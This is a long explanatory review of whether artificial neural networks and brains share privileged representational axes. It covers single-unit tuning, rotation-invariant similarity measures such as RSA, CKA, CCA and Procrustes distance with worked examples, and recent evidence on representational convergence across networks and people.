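# Privileged Representational Axes in Brains and Artificial Neural Networks: What Comparing the Tuning of Single Units Shows

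## What would it mean for a network to have privileged axes?

A neural network, biological or artificial, has privileged representational axes if the response patterns of its single units match those of units in other networks more closely than they would if the axes were chosen arbitrarily. Two networks can carry the same information but divide it among their units differently, so units in one may have no counterparts in the other even if both networks group stimuli in the same way. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over whether to study single neurons or whole populations, and researchers trying to work out what artificial networks compute now have much the same argument.

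A unit is a single element whose activity researchers measure. In an artificial network, it is an artificial neuron or a channel, which is one filter that an image-processing layer applies at every position in the image. In a brain, it is a neuron, a recording site or a voxel, the small block of tissue that functional MRI (fMRI) measures as a single value. A voxel averages over many neurons, so it gives only indirect evidence about individual neurons.

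### Responses as a table and as a space

Suppose a researcher shows M stimuli to a network with N units and records the responses in a matrix X, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. Each row contains the whole population's response to one stimulus, and each column contains one unit's responses to all the stimuli, called its tuning curve. Neuroscientists traditionally use "tuning curve" for a response plotted against one property, such as the angle of an edge. The broader definition used here also covers stimuli like photographs, which have no single property to plot against.

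Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe the usual way to picture the rows, which is as points in activation space, a space with one dimension for each unit. Each point is a stimulus, and its coordinates are the units' responses to it. Any direction in this space is an axis, and the native axes are those along which only one unit's response varies. The distances between the points make up the representational geometry.

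Suppose a network has two units, one that responds to vertical bars and one that responds to horizontal bars. A vertical bar, a horizontal bar, a cross made of both, and a blank screen then produce the responses (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,0). Rotating these points by 45 degrees around the origin moves each point (x, y) to ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2).

| Stimulus | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1, rotated | Unit 2, rotated |
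|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical bar | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Horizontal bar | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cross | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Blank | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The points form a square with sides of length 1 and diagonals of length √2. The rotation stands this square on a corner, which leaves all six distances between stimuli unchanged but changes both tuning curves. Neither rotated unit looks like a detector of vertical bars. Rotated unit 1 measures how much more vertical than horizontal bar there is in the picture, so it responds identically to a cross and to a blank screen. Rotated unit 2 measures the total amount of bar.

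The same holds with any number of units. A rotation multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix Q (QQᵀ = I), which preserves the distance between any two rows. Reflections are also orthogonal, so they preserve these distances too. Each new tuning curve is a weighted sum of the old ones. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) write in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* that the tuning curves determine the geometry, but many different sets of tuning curves produce the same geometry.

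Swapping unit 1 and unit 2 also multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix, but it only renumbers the units. Since the numbering of neurons carries no meaning, two networks count as having the same axes if they have the same tuning curves, in any order.

The most widely used similarity measures ignore rotation, and therefore the choice of axes, for serious reasons. If a later stage of processing reads X through a set of weights w, it can get exactly the same values from the rotated units by using the weights Qᵀw. Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that the geometry therefore determines how well any distinction among the stimuli can be decoded, provided the noise is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on the stimulus. The geometry does not show whether the information is concentrated in a few selective units or spread thinly over all of them. Comparing distances is also convenient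 because, as Kriegeskorte and Kievit note, researchers do not have to decide which voxel in one person corresponds to which voxel in another.

### Tuned cells and mixed cells

The habit of looking at columns comes from research on vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that many neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area for vision) fire most for an edge at a particular orientation and position. A bell-shaped tuning curve describes such a cell well, and its axis is easy to name. Similar edge detectors appear in the first layer of artificial networks trained on photographs. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, before and after a random rotation. The rotated filters retain hardly any trace of edge detectors, although a measure that ignores rotation would treat the two sets as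 the same.

Wang and Ponce (2026) write in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* that describing neurons by simple features fails in higher visual areas, further from the eye, where neurons respond to diverse and unpredictable things. In work on prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and complex tasks, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues introduced the term mixed selectivity for neurons whose responses depend on a combination of variables.

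Mixing can be linear or nonlinear. Rotated unit 2 is a linear mixture because its response is a weighted sum of "vertical present" and "horizontal present". A unit that responds only to the cross, with the tuning curve (0,0,1,0), is a nonlinear mixture because no weighted sum of the two features gives that pattern. Adding the cross unit as a third dimension moves the cross out of the plane that contained all four points. A linear readout can then separate the single bars from the other two pictures by adding units 1 and 2 and subtracting twice the cross unit, which was impossible when the four points formed a flat square. According to the review *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, the benefit of nonlinear mixing is that it adds dimensions to the population code, and the number of classifications a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of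 dimensions.

Mixed selectivity does not by itself show that a network's axes are arbitrary. A rotation can only produce linear mixtures, and the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* reports that recordings contain few of them. Nonlinear mixtures change the geometry, so they are not rotated versions of purely tuned cells, and the same nonlinear mixture could in principle appear in every individual. But the review also describes the mixing weights as varying from cell to cell, with no distinct categories of cell. If each animal's weights were effectively drawn at random, there would be no particular reason to expect a neuron in one animal to have a close match in another. Mixed selectivity is therefore compatible with tuning that recurs across individuals and with tuning that does not, and only a comparison between individuals can show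 which is the case. Researchers also disagree about the extent of mixing in prefrontal cortex. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* still presents structured, low-dimensional tuning and high-dimensional nonlinear mixing as competing accounts.

### Two hypotheses and the ground between them

Khosla and Williams turned the dispute into two predictions about networks trained separately. Under the convergent basis hypothesis (a basis is a complete set of axes), networks that start from different random weights arrive at similar tuning curves. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, they may arrive at similar subspaces, but with arbitrarily rotated axes. Khosla and Williams summarize the first hypothesis as "tuning matters" and the second as "geometry is all you need".

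If the convergent basis hypothesis is right, two networks trained on pictures of bars would each have a unit for vertical bars, though its number may differ between them. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis, both networks would still contain the square of four points, but the angle between the units' axes and the vertical-bar axis would depend on the starting weights. It might be 10 degrees in one network and 63 degrees in the other.

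Much of the evidence on privileged axes comes from the rotation test, which distinguishes the two cases by rotating one network. If the original axes were arbitrary, the rotation makes the unit-by-unit match no worse on average, but if they were special, the match gets worse. In the bar example, a copy of the network contains a perfect counterpart for the vertical-bar unit, but rotating the copy by 45 degrees lowers the best available correlation to 0.71.

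Networks can pass the test to different degrees. Khosla and Williams reported that image-classifying networks converge on bases that are "similar (though obviously not identical)". This is a claim that the bases are more similar than chance would predict, and many units could still have no good counterpart.

An earlier comparison had already suggested an intermediate case. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks of the same design from different random weights and found that some features appeared reliably in several networks while others did not. They also found signs that a small group of units can span the same subspace in each network even though the individual axes within the group differ, which would amount to rotation confined to a few dimensions at a time.

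A single average score cannot distinguish these possibilities. A mean correlation of 0.5 between matched units could come from half the units having a perfect match and the rest having none, or from every unit having a mediocre match. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 language models with one another, with brain recordings and with linguistic features. The native axes matched better than randomly rotated ones, but much less well than the best rotation the researchers could find. The term "partially canonical" describes this intermediate result, which is an average over units and doesn't show how the agreement is distributed among them.

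### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Researchers use the word "privileged" in at least three senses, which causes confusion. It can describe a network's architecture, where the network's features lie, or what separately trained networks have in common.

The architectural claim is that a network's design makes some axes special before any training. A two-layer network without nonlinearities computes W₂W₁x from an input x. Inserting a rotation O after the first layer and its inverse before the second leaves the output unchanged, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) use this example in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* to show that a single unit in such a network could represent any feature.

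Most layers, however, apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. The most common is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. It doesn't change the responses of the original bar units, since none of them is negative. But it moves the rotated units' response to the horizontal bar from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), halfway between the blank and the cross. The four points no longer form a square, and no linear readout can recover the original responses of unit 2. So the direction of the axes matters in a layer with a ReLU. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "privileged basis" in this architectural sense. It attributes a privileged basis to the neurons of convolutional networks and of transformer MLP layers (the blocks of the language-model architecture that apply a nonlinearity unit by unit), but not to word embeddings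 or the transformer's residual stream, the running sum that its layers read from and add to.

The alignment claim is that a network's features, the properties of the input that it represents, line up with its units. Elhage and colleagues say that a privileged basis makes this alignment more likely but does not guarantee it. One obstacle to alignment is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units.

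The convergence claim is that separately trained networks, or separate brains, end up with the same axes. Khosla and Williams's two hypotheses are about this claim, and it is the only one of the three that requires comparing networks. Researchers can check the architecture by looking at the design, or by rotating a layer and seeing what stops working. They can check alignment by testing one network's units against a list of features.

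Brown and colleagues provide good evidence that the architectural claim can be true without the convergence claim. They took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, applied a random rotation to the inputs of a layer's nonlinearity, froze the rotated layer and retrained everything after it. They repeated this layer by layer, and retraining could not undo the damage. The error rose about as much as if the rotated layers had never been trained. But networks trained from different random weights did not converge to a unique basis, which suggests that more than one basis works well even though a random one does not. This conflicts less with Khosla and Williams than it may seem to, because converging to a unique basis is a much stronger requirement than matching better than chance.

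Alignment and convergence can also occur separately. One network might have units cleanly tuned to vertical and horizontal bars while another has units just as cleanly tuned to bars leaning left and right. A researcher could interpret both networks even though they share no units. Conversely, two networks might share a unit whose tuning curve no one can put into words. Khosla and Williams observe that most hidden units seem to have no describable meaning but still matter to performance, and they consider it an advantage that tuning curves can be compared directly without labels. De Varda and colleagues make the same distinction between whether an axis recurs and what it represents.

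### What depends on the answer

De Varda and colleagues argue that if the axes are arbitrary, inspecting a single unit reveals no more than inspecting a random direction in activation space, and only methods that work with directions or subspaces make sense. If the axes are privileged, inspecting single units is justified, and comparisons that ignore rotation discard real structure.

That is right, but it combines two of the three claims, alignment and convergence. A researcher needs alignment to interpret one unit in one network, and convergence to apply the findings to other networks. Without convergence, a careful study of a curve-detecting unit in one network doesn't help explain the units of another, and researchers have to catalogue the units of every newly trained network separately. Convergence also makes it less likely that a unit's tuning is an accident of the starting weights.

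The question also matters in neuroscience, where scientists who use an artificial network as a model of a brain area have to decide whether to require a match at the level of single units. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) raises this question directly. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported axes that were consistent between individuals, between artificial networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. If that result holds up, a model that matches a brain area's representational geometry but not the tuning of its single units is missing something about the brain.

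A network may have privileged axes even if its units each respond to several unrelated things, as units in large language models usually do. De Varda and colleagues point out that such a unit can still carry more information about one particular feature than a random combination of all the units would. Researchers can measure whether it does.

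## What do the standard similarity measures compare, and what do they ignore?

To compare two networks, researchers show both the same M stimuli and record a response matrix from each, X and Y. A similarity measure turns these into a single score. Every measure ignores some changes to X or Y, meaning that they don't affect the score, so a high score is no evidence about whether the networks differ in those ways. With minor qualifications, the most popular measures all ignore rotation, so none of them can show on its own whether two networks share axes.

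The standard measures differ in what else they ignore. Canonical correlation analysis ignores every invertible linear map, which can stretch and skew activation space as well as rotate it. Linear predictivity ignores such maps in only one of the two networks. Representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment and Procrustes distance ignore rotation and uniform scaling, but not uneven stretching.

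In the formulas below, X and Y are centered, so each unit's average response is zero. The norm ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of A.

### Measures that ignore stretching

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the units in X and a weighted sum of the units in Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the stimuli. It then finds more pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until it has k pairs, where k is the number of units in the smaller network. A common summary is the average squared correlation, (ρ₁² + … + ρₖ²)/k. Replacing X with XA, for any invertible matrix A, doesn't change the result, because any weighted sum of the old units is also a weighted sum of the new ones.

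*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that any measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation with at least as many units as stimuli. This is because an invertible linear map can turn any set of linearly independent response patterns into any other set of the same size. A layer with 10,000 units tested on 1,000 images has enough units for this to apply, and layers that wide are common.

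Singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which Maithra Raghu and colleagues proposed, reduces the problem by discarding the directions with the least variance before running CCA. It keeps enough principal components of each matrix to explain a chosen share of the variance, often 99%. Stretching a representation can then change the score, but only if it changes which components are kept.

Linear predictivity is the share of variance in one network that a linear regression on the other can explain:

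R² = 1 − min_B ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

The weights B can undo any invertible linear map of Y, the predicting network, so these maps don't change the score. For X, the network being predicted, only rotation and uniform scaling leave the score unchanged. Ridge regression, a common variant, penalizes large weights, so stretching Y can change the score. Another common variant averages a separate R² for each neuron, which can make the score depend slightly on the axes of X.

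Unlike the other measures, linear predictivity depends on which system is used to predict the other. A network with units for vertical bars, horizontal bars and crosses predicts the two-unit bar network perfectly, but the two-unit network explains only two thirds of the variance of the cross unit. For this reason, Alex Williams warns in The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* (2026) against treating predictive accuracy as similarity. A high regression score means one system contains the information needed to reconstruct the other, while a high geometric score means both organize that information in the same way. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rates artificial networks as models of the brain, use regression.

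### Measures that ignore only rotation and uniform scaling

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher computes the distance between every pair of stimuli in X, which gives M(M − 1)/2 numbers, does the same for Y, and correlates the two lists. Psychologists used this idea before neuroscientists did. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes them comparing two sets of relations among the same objects in 1970, under the name second-order isomorphism. Because RSA compares only distances between stimuli, X and Y can have different numbers or kinds of units. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes the matrix of distances as a summary that leaves out the roles of individual neurons.

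The 45-degree rotation of the bar example leaves every distance unchanged, so RSA gives a perfect score of 1.

One popular version of RSA is an exception because it defines the similarity of two stimuli as the Pearson correlation between their response patterns, which involves subtracting each stimulus's average response across units. That average depends on the native axes, so rotation can change the result. In the bar network, the responses to the vertical and horizontal bars have a correlation of −1. After the rotation, both units respond equally to the vertical bar, so its correlation with any other stimulus is undefined. This dependence on the axes is a side effect of the subtraction, and it doesn't make this version of RSA a suitable test for shared axes.

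Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced as a way to compare networks, has the formula

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX measures how strongly one unit of Y varies together with one unit of X. Kornblith and colleagues show that the sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the entrywise products of XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Those two matrices contain the dot products between responses to different stimuli, so CKA compares geometries even though its formula can be written in terms of units.

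After centering, the bar network's rows are (0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). XᵀX is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, whose norm is √2, and the rotated copy gives the same matrix. When the network is compared with itself, the entries of YᵀX are 1, 0, 0 and 1. When it is compared with the rotated copy, they are 0.71, −0.71, 0.71 and 0.71. The squares add up to 2 in both cases, so CKA is 2/(√2 × √2) = 1 in both, even though each unit has a perfect match in the first comparison and only partial matches in the second.

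Procrustes distance rotates one network onto the other as well as possible and measures what is left over. After scaling both matrices to norm 1, it is

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖X − YQ‖

where Q can be any rotation or reflection. Khosla and Williams give an equivalent form that also works for networks of different sizes, d² = 2 − 2s, where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. For the bar network and its rotated copy, XᵀY has two singular values of ½, so s = 1 and the distance is 0. If Q could only renumber the units, the smallest possible distance would be 0.77. Khosla and Williams's soft matching, which pairs up units, builds on that stricter comparison.

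Duplicating a unit in the bar network gives the opposite result. Suppose another network has 100 copies of the vertical-bar unit and one horizontal-bar unit. Every unit in either network has a perfect counterpart in the other, but the distance between the vertical bar and the blank grows from 1 to 10. The table compares the original network with the rotated copy and with the network of duplicated units, using Euclidean distances and Pearson correlation for RSA.

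| Measure | Rotated by 45 degrees | 100 copies of unit 1 |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 1 | 1 |
| Linear predictivity, either direction | 1 | 1 |
| RSA | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 |
| Procrustes distance (0 means identical) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Best correlation between single units | 0.71 | 1 |

RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance rank these two networks in the wrong order if the aim is to compare their axes, so scores on these measures don't show whether two networks share axes. CCA and linear predictivity do not distinguish between any of the networks. SVCCA with a 99% threshold would discard the lopsided network's horizontal-bar unit, since that unit carries just under 1% of the variance.

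*Contravariance Theory* points out that sampling a brain area unevenly with electrodes affects RSA and CKA in the same way as duplicating units. A low score could therefore mean that the model differs from the brain, or that the electrodes were in a patch of similar cells.

### Should a measure ignore the axes?

The usual argument for ignoring axes is that the next layer can compensate for any change to them, whether a rotation or a stretch. If XA replaces X, for any invertible A, the next layer can produce the same output by replacing its weight matrix W with A⁻¹W. Raghu and colleagues concluded that a good measure should ignore every invertible linear map.

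Kornblith and colleagues agree that a similarity measure should ignore rotation, but not that it should ignore stretching. Besides the problem with wide layers, they object that stretching affects training, because gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the input varies most. Networks trained from different random weights also develop similar large principal components, and a measure that ignores stretching discards this similarity. Rotating the activity a layer is trained on, by contrast, doesn't change the distribution of its training paths, as long as the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction.

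They also trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different random weights and tested whether each layer's most similar layer in another network was its true counterpart. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, at best 15.1% with SVCCA and at best 10.6% with CCA. In transformers, where all the layers had the same width, every measure did reasonably well and the differences were small. This is good evidence that CKA is better than CCA at recognizing corresponding layers in convolutional networks, but it doesn't justify ignoring rotation. The test included no measure that was sensitive to single units, and CKA would have scored 99.3% even if someone had randomly rotated every layer.

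The absorption argument covers only the layer that reads the activity. In the layer that produces the activity, a nonlinearity applied to each unit separately prevents the same absorption, as the ReLU did in the bar example. The only invertible linear maps that give the same result whether applied before or after a layer of ReLUs are those that reorder units and multiply each by a positive constant. *Contravariance Theory* uses this fact to prove that, under certain conditions, networks that match up to a linear map must also match unit by unit.

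I think both sides are right about the part of the network they describe, and Kornblith and colleagues' remaining argument doesn't settle the matter.

They note that a measure has to ignore how the units are numbered, and that a measure that ignores rotation does this. But such a measure also ignores many other differences, because two units can swap numbers in only one way, while their axes can be rotated by any angle.

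A recent experiment suggests that the information these measures discard can matter for behavior. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained networks on handwritten digits, with and without an added objective that changed how the units were functionally organized. The objective did not change RSA, CKA or Procrustes scores by a statistically significant amount, but the two groups of networks differed in how well they handled unfamiliar kinds of input. The result shows that networks can differ in ways these measures miss, but not that either group had privileged axes.

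### How the scores can mislead

Even when the scores are used only to compare geometry, a few strong signals can dominate them. If two identical networks have one principal component with 90% of the variance and another with 10%, the first contributes almost 99% of the numerator of CKA, because CKA squares the variances, and 90% of the corresponding sum in Procrustes distance.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Biases*, show that the strongest signals in a network need not be the most important. They trained small networks to report two features of a string of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one particular input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both tasks perfectly, but in the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. RSA rated networks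 trained on both tasks as very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. It also rated networks trained only on the hard task as not particularly similar to one another.

Comparing single units doesn't remove this problem. Lampinen and colleagues found that even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one, so two units could match well because of the easy feature alone.

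Similarity measures can also score two equally good codes as different when the stimuli have a symmetry. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, consider four ReLU neurons that encode a direction on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle gives an equally good code, since a linear readout can still recover every direction. Suppose the test stimuli are the directions 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the neurons prefer exactly those directions, each stimulus activates one neuron, and the four responses are all √2 apart, like the corners of a tetrahedron. If the preferred directions lie halfway between the tested ones, each stimulus activates two neurons, and the responses form a flat square with sides of length 1. CKA between these two codes is 0.82,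 and the best correlation between single units is 0.58.

RSA and CKA correctly detect that those four stimuli have different geometries in the two codes. This doesn't mean that the codes as a whole differ in what they can do, because testing the directions in between would reverse the two shapes. The effect shrinks quickly as more neurons cover the circle. With four neurons, the similarity of neighboring stimuli can vary by 0.5, but with 16 it varies by only about 0.02. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth show that training can bring the problem back in larger networks, either by aligning many neurons until there are effectively four or, under a penalty on activity, by silencing all but four.

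The standard CKA score is also biased when units far outnumber stimuli. Even random responses then make all the stimuli look about equally far apart in both networks, which pushes the score toward 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses this bias, which is a particular danger with brain data.

### When the measures disagree

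As these differences suggest, the measures disagree about real networks. Ansh Soni, Sudhanshu Srivastava and colleagues compared them across many models and brain datasets in a 2024 preprint, revised in July 2026, whose title states that conclusions about the alignment of networks and brains "depend strongly on the chosen similarity measure". *Contravariance Theory* gives their correlations across models as 0.73 between ridge regression and RSA, 0.67 between ridge regression and CKA, and 0.64 between RSA and CKA. Squared, these correlations mean that one measure accounts for between 41% and 53% of the variance in another. The measures are therefore substantially related, but two of them can still pick different models as the most brain-like. *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), a survey updated since, reports the preprint's conclusion that researchers often chose a measure because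 others in the field used it or because it was mathematically elegant, rather than because it suited their problem.

The low correlation between RSA and CKA is surprising, because The Transmitter article describes them as formally equivalent once RSA includes a centering step. The disagreement must then come largely from seemingly minor choices, such as whether to center the data and how to define and correlate the distances. These choices can reverse a conclusion. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared all 91 pairs of 14 language models. RSA similarity rose with the capability of the pair (rank correlation 0.68), while CKA similarity fell (−0.38). A researcher using only RSA would have concluded that better models become more alike, but CKA would not have supported that conclusion.

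Researchers have tried to settle which measure is best by testing them against outside criteria. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) found that RSA and soft matching distinguished different kinds of vision model, and different regions of visual cortex, better than linear predictivity did. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) found that RSA and CKA tracked similarities in behavior better than ridge regression did. *Contravariance Theory* objects that many of the networks in that comparison had random filters and performed badly. It predicts the opposite result for networks that are good at their task, but nobody has tested this yet.

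There is also evidence that the choice of measure matters less than these disputes suggest. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) applied RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance to 27 representations while holding everything else fixed, and the three measures ranked them similarly. However, much of this agreement came from the large gap between trained models and controls, and CKA in particular ranked some trained models higher or lower than the other measures did. The number of stimulus categories also mattered, because five categories give only ten pairwise distances. Rank-based RSA could therefore take only a limited set of values, and four models got exactly the same score.

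## How much do networks and brains share when axes are ignored?

The convergent and arbitrary basis hypotheses differ about axes, but both assume that separately trained networks represent largely the same information in similar subspaces. There is good evidence for this, though it is much stronger for networks trained on the same kind of data than for pairs of image and language models. Nearly all of it comes from methods that ignore rotation, or that fit a rotation or a linear map before scoring the match.

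### Dimensions that vision networks share

Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, scored over 200,000 dimensions of vision networks by how widely other networks share them. Each dimension was a principal component of a layer, or weighted sum of the units' activity. They used ridge regression to predict each component's responses to 872 photographs from a second network's activity, and correlated the predicted and actual responses on held-out photographs. A component's universality was the median of these correlations across all the other networks. The score is near 1 when the other networks carry the same signal somewhere in their activity, and near 0 when they don't.

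Chen and Bonner did this for 20 copies of one image classifier with different starting weights, 19 classifiers with different architectures, and 9 networks of one design trained on different tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles. In all three groups, most components scored near 0 and a small minority scored near 1. They also predicted each component from the fMRI responses of eight people who had seen the same photographs. These predictions were most accurate for the universal components, and almost no components were both predictable from brain data and specific to one kind of network.

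The brain data predicted the dimensions shared by trained networks much better than those shared by twenty networks with random weights. The random networks shared some dimensions because photographs have regularities that survive random filtering.

The networks may have a lot in common even though many scores are near 0. Chen and Bonner counted every component equally, regardless of its variance, and the components with the most variance tended to be more universal.

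When they reduced each network to its ten or five most universal dimensions, its RSA score with human visual cortex barely fell, and for the trained networks it rose slightly on average. They conclude that a small set of shared dimensions accounts for most of the measured similarity between networks and visual cortex. The result is partly due to RSA itself, since later work from the same laboratory found that a conventional version of it responds to only a handful of dimensions and can't distinguish a low-dimensional representation from a high-dimensional one. Networks and brains may therefore share many more dimensions, even though fewer than ten are enough to reproduce an RSA score.

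### Dimensions that people share

That later work is Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner (2025), in *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex*. They used the same fMRI dataset, in which each person saw up to about 10,000 photographs. To compare two people, they found the rotation that best aligned one person's voxels with the other's on a set of training photographs. This gives pairs of directions, one in each brain, ranked by how much their responses vary together. They then measured each pair on held-out photographs with

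r_k = Σ_k(X, Y) / √(Σ_k(X, X) Σ_k(Y, Y))

The numerator is the covariance between the two people at rank k. The denominator uses the variance that repeats within each person when they see the same photograph again, so noise doesn't count as a difference between people.

The reliable signals detected within one person spanned nearly four orders of magnitude of rank, or almost 10,000 dimensions. The shared signals detected between people spanned slightly more than two, but only 766 photographs had been shown at least twice to everyone, which limited how many shared dimensions could be detected. The shared variance fell roughly as rank to the power −1.5, so the hundredth dimension had about a thousandth of the variance of the first and would barely affect a measure that weights dimensions by variance.

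Several checks supported the result. Shuffling the photographs removed the signal, a frontal region gave a much weaker one, and the pattern recurred in a second fMRI dataset and in electrode recordings from monkeys. But Gauthaman and colleagues detected the weaker signals by averaging over bins of neighboring ranks. They therefore showed that dimensions around the hundredth are shared on average, but did not identify each one. Differences between people also grew gradually with rank.

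When Gauthaman and colleagues aligned the brains by anatomy alone, without the fitted rotation, they found only about ten shared dimensions. Anatomical alignment pairs each voxel with the voxel in the same place, so if two people had voxels with identical tuning in different places, it would miss the match. A rotation would find it, since reordering the voxels is one kind of rotation. The low count therefore does not establish that people's axes are arbitrary. Gauthaman and colleagues also note that a more precise anatomical alignment might reveal more shared dimensions.

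RSA places this agreement in similar parts of the brain. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) compared eight people with one another and with 37 models, region by region. Regions whose geometry was more similar between people were also more similar to vision models (R² = 0.94). Some of this correlation must reflect recording quality, because the geometries also agreed better between people where the signal was more reliable.

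### Stimuli on which models agree

These scores average over a whole set of stimuli, which hides differences between stimuli. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues divided a fixed set into stimuli on which artificial models agreed and stimuli on which they disagreed. The models also differed most from brains on the stimuli where they disagreed with one another. Like Chen and Bonner's result, this suggests that models share with brains what they share with one another.

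Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, object that in this design a stimulus can count as high-agreement or low-agreement depending on what else is in the set. They instead rotate the responses of many networks into one common space. They average the responses, rotate each network's responses to fit the average as well as possible, then recompute the average and repeat until it stops changing. They then apply the fitted rotations to new stimuli and measure how close together the networks place each one. This measure doesn't depend on the other test stimuli.

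In a test of 21 image classifiers on 5,000 new photographs, a photograph's nearest neighbor in another network was the same photograph at least 64% of the time for every classifier, compared with 0.02% by chance. The individual dimensions of the common space matched less closely, with average correlations between 0.35 and 0.53. The networks agreed most on typical examples of a category and least on cluttered or ambiguous pictures. This pattern held across very different groups of networks, but networks with random weights agreed on a largely unrelated set of pictures.

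### Do better models converge on one representation?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues made the much more ambitious claim that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. For their main evidence, they gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the images' captions to language models. They then measured how many of an image's ten nearest neighbors had captions among the ten nearest neighbors of its own caption. This overlap was larger for more capable language models.

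Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can get higher scores without being more similar. Wider models can score higher because CKA is biased when units outnumber stimuli, and some of these networks had eight times as many units as there were images. Deeper models can score higher because researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models have more pairs that could score high by chance.

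To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and captions, recalculated the best score many times, and used a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, which is still a trend but a much weaker one. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, and for neighbor overlap it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are near each other but show little sign of converging on a global geometry, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

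*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that neighbor overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate these two differences, the paper compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the stimuli using the smallest total length of links. After calibration, the overlap between trees also rose with model capacity, but the trends for both trees and neighbors flattened as the comparison required distances to match more exactly.

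The most serious objection is that the test was too small. Among 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbors are the nearest 1%, and they may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the pool of candidates to 15 million. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62. The vision-language overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbors grew with the pool to remain the nearest 1%. Vision and language models therefore represent broad categories similarly but arrange the details differently. Longer captions helped, but the benefit leveled off at 100 to 250 words and didn't close the gap.

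Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to see whether the original trend had continued. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, agreement with the vision model leveled off among the stronger recent models. On two benchmarks closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend. The chance level of CKA is higher in layers whose activity varies along more dimensions, and the layer pair with the highest chance level largely determines how much the correction subtracts from the best score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the rank correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared layers at a fixed depth, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested.

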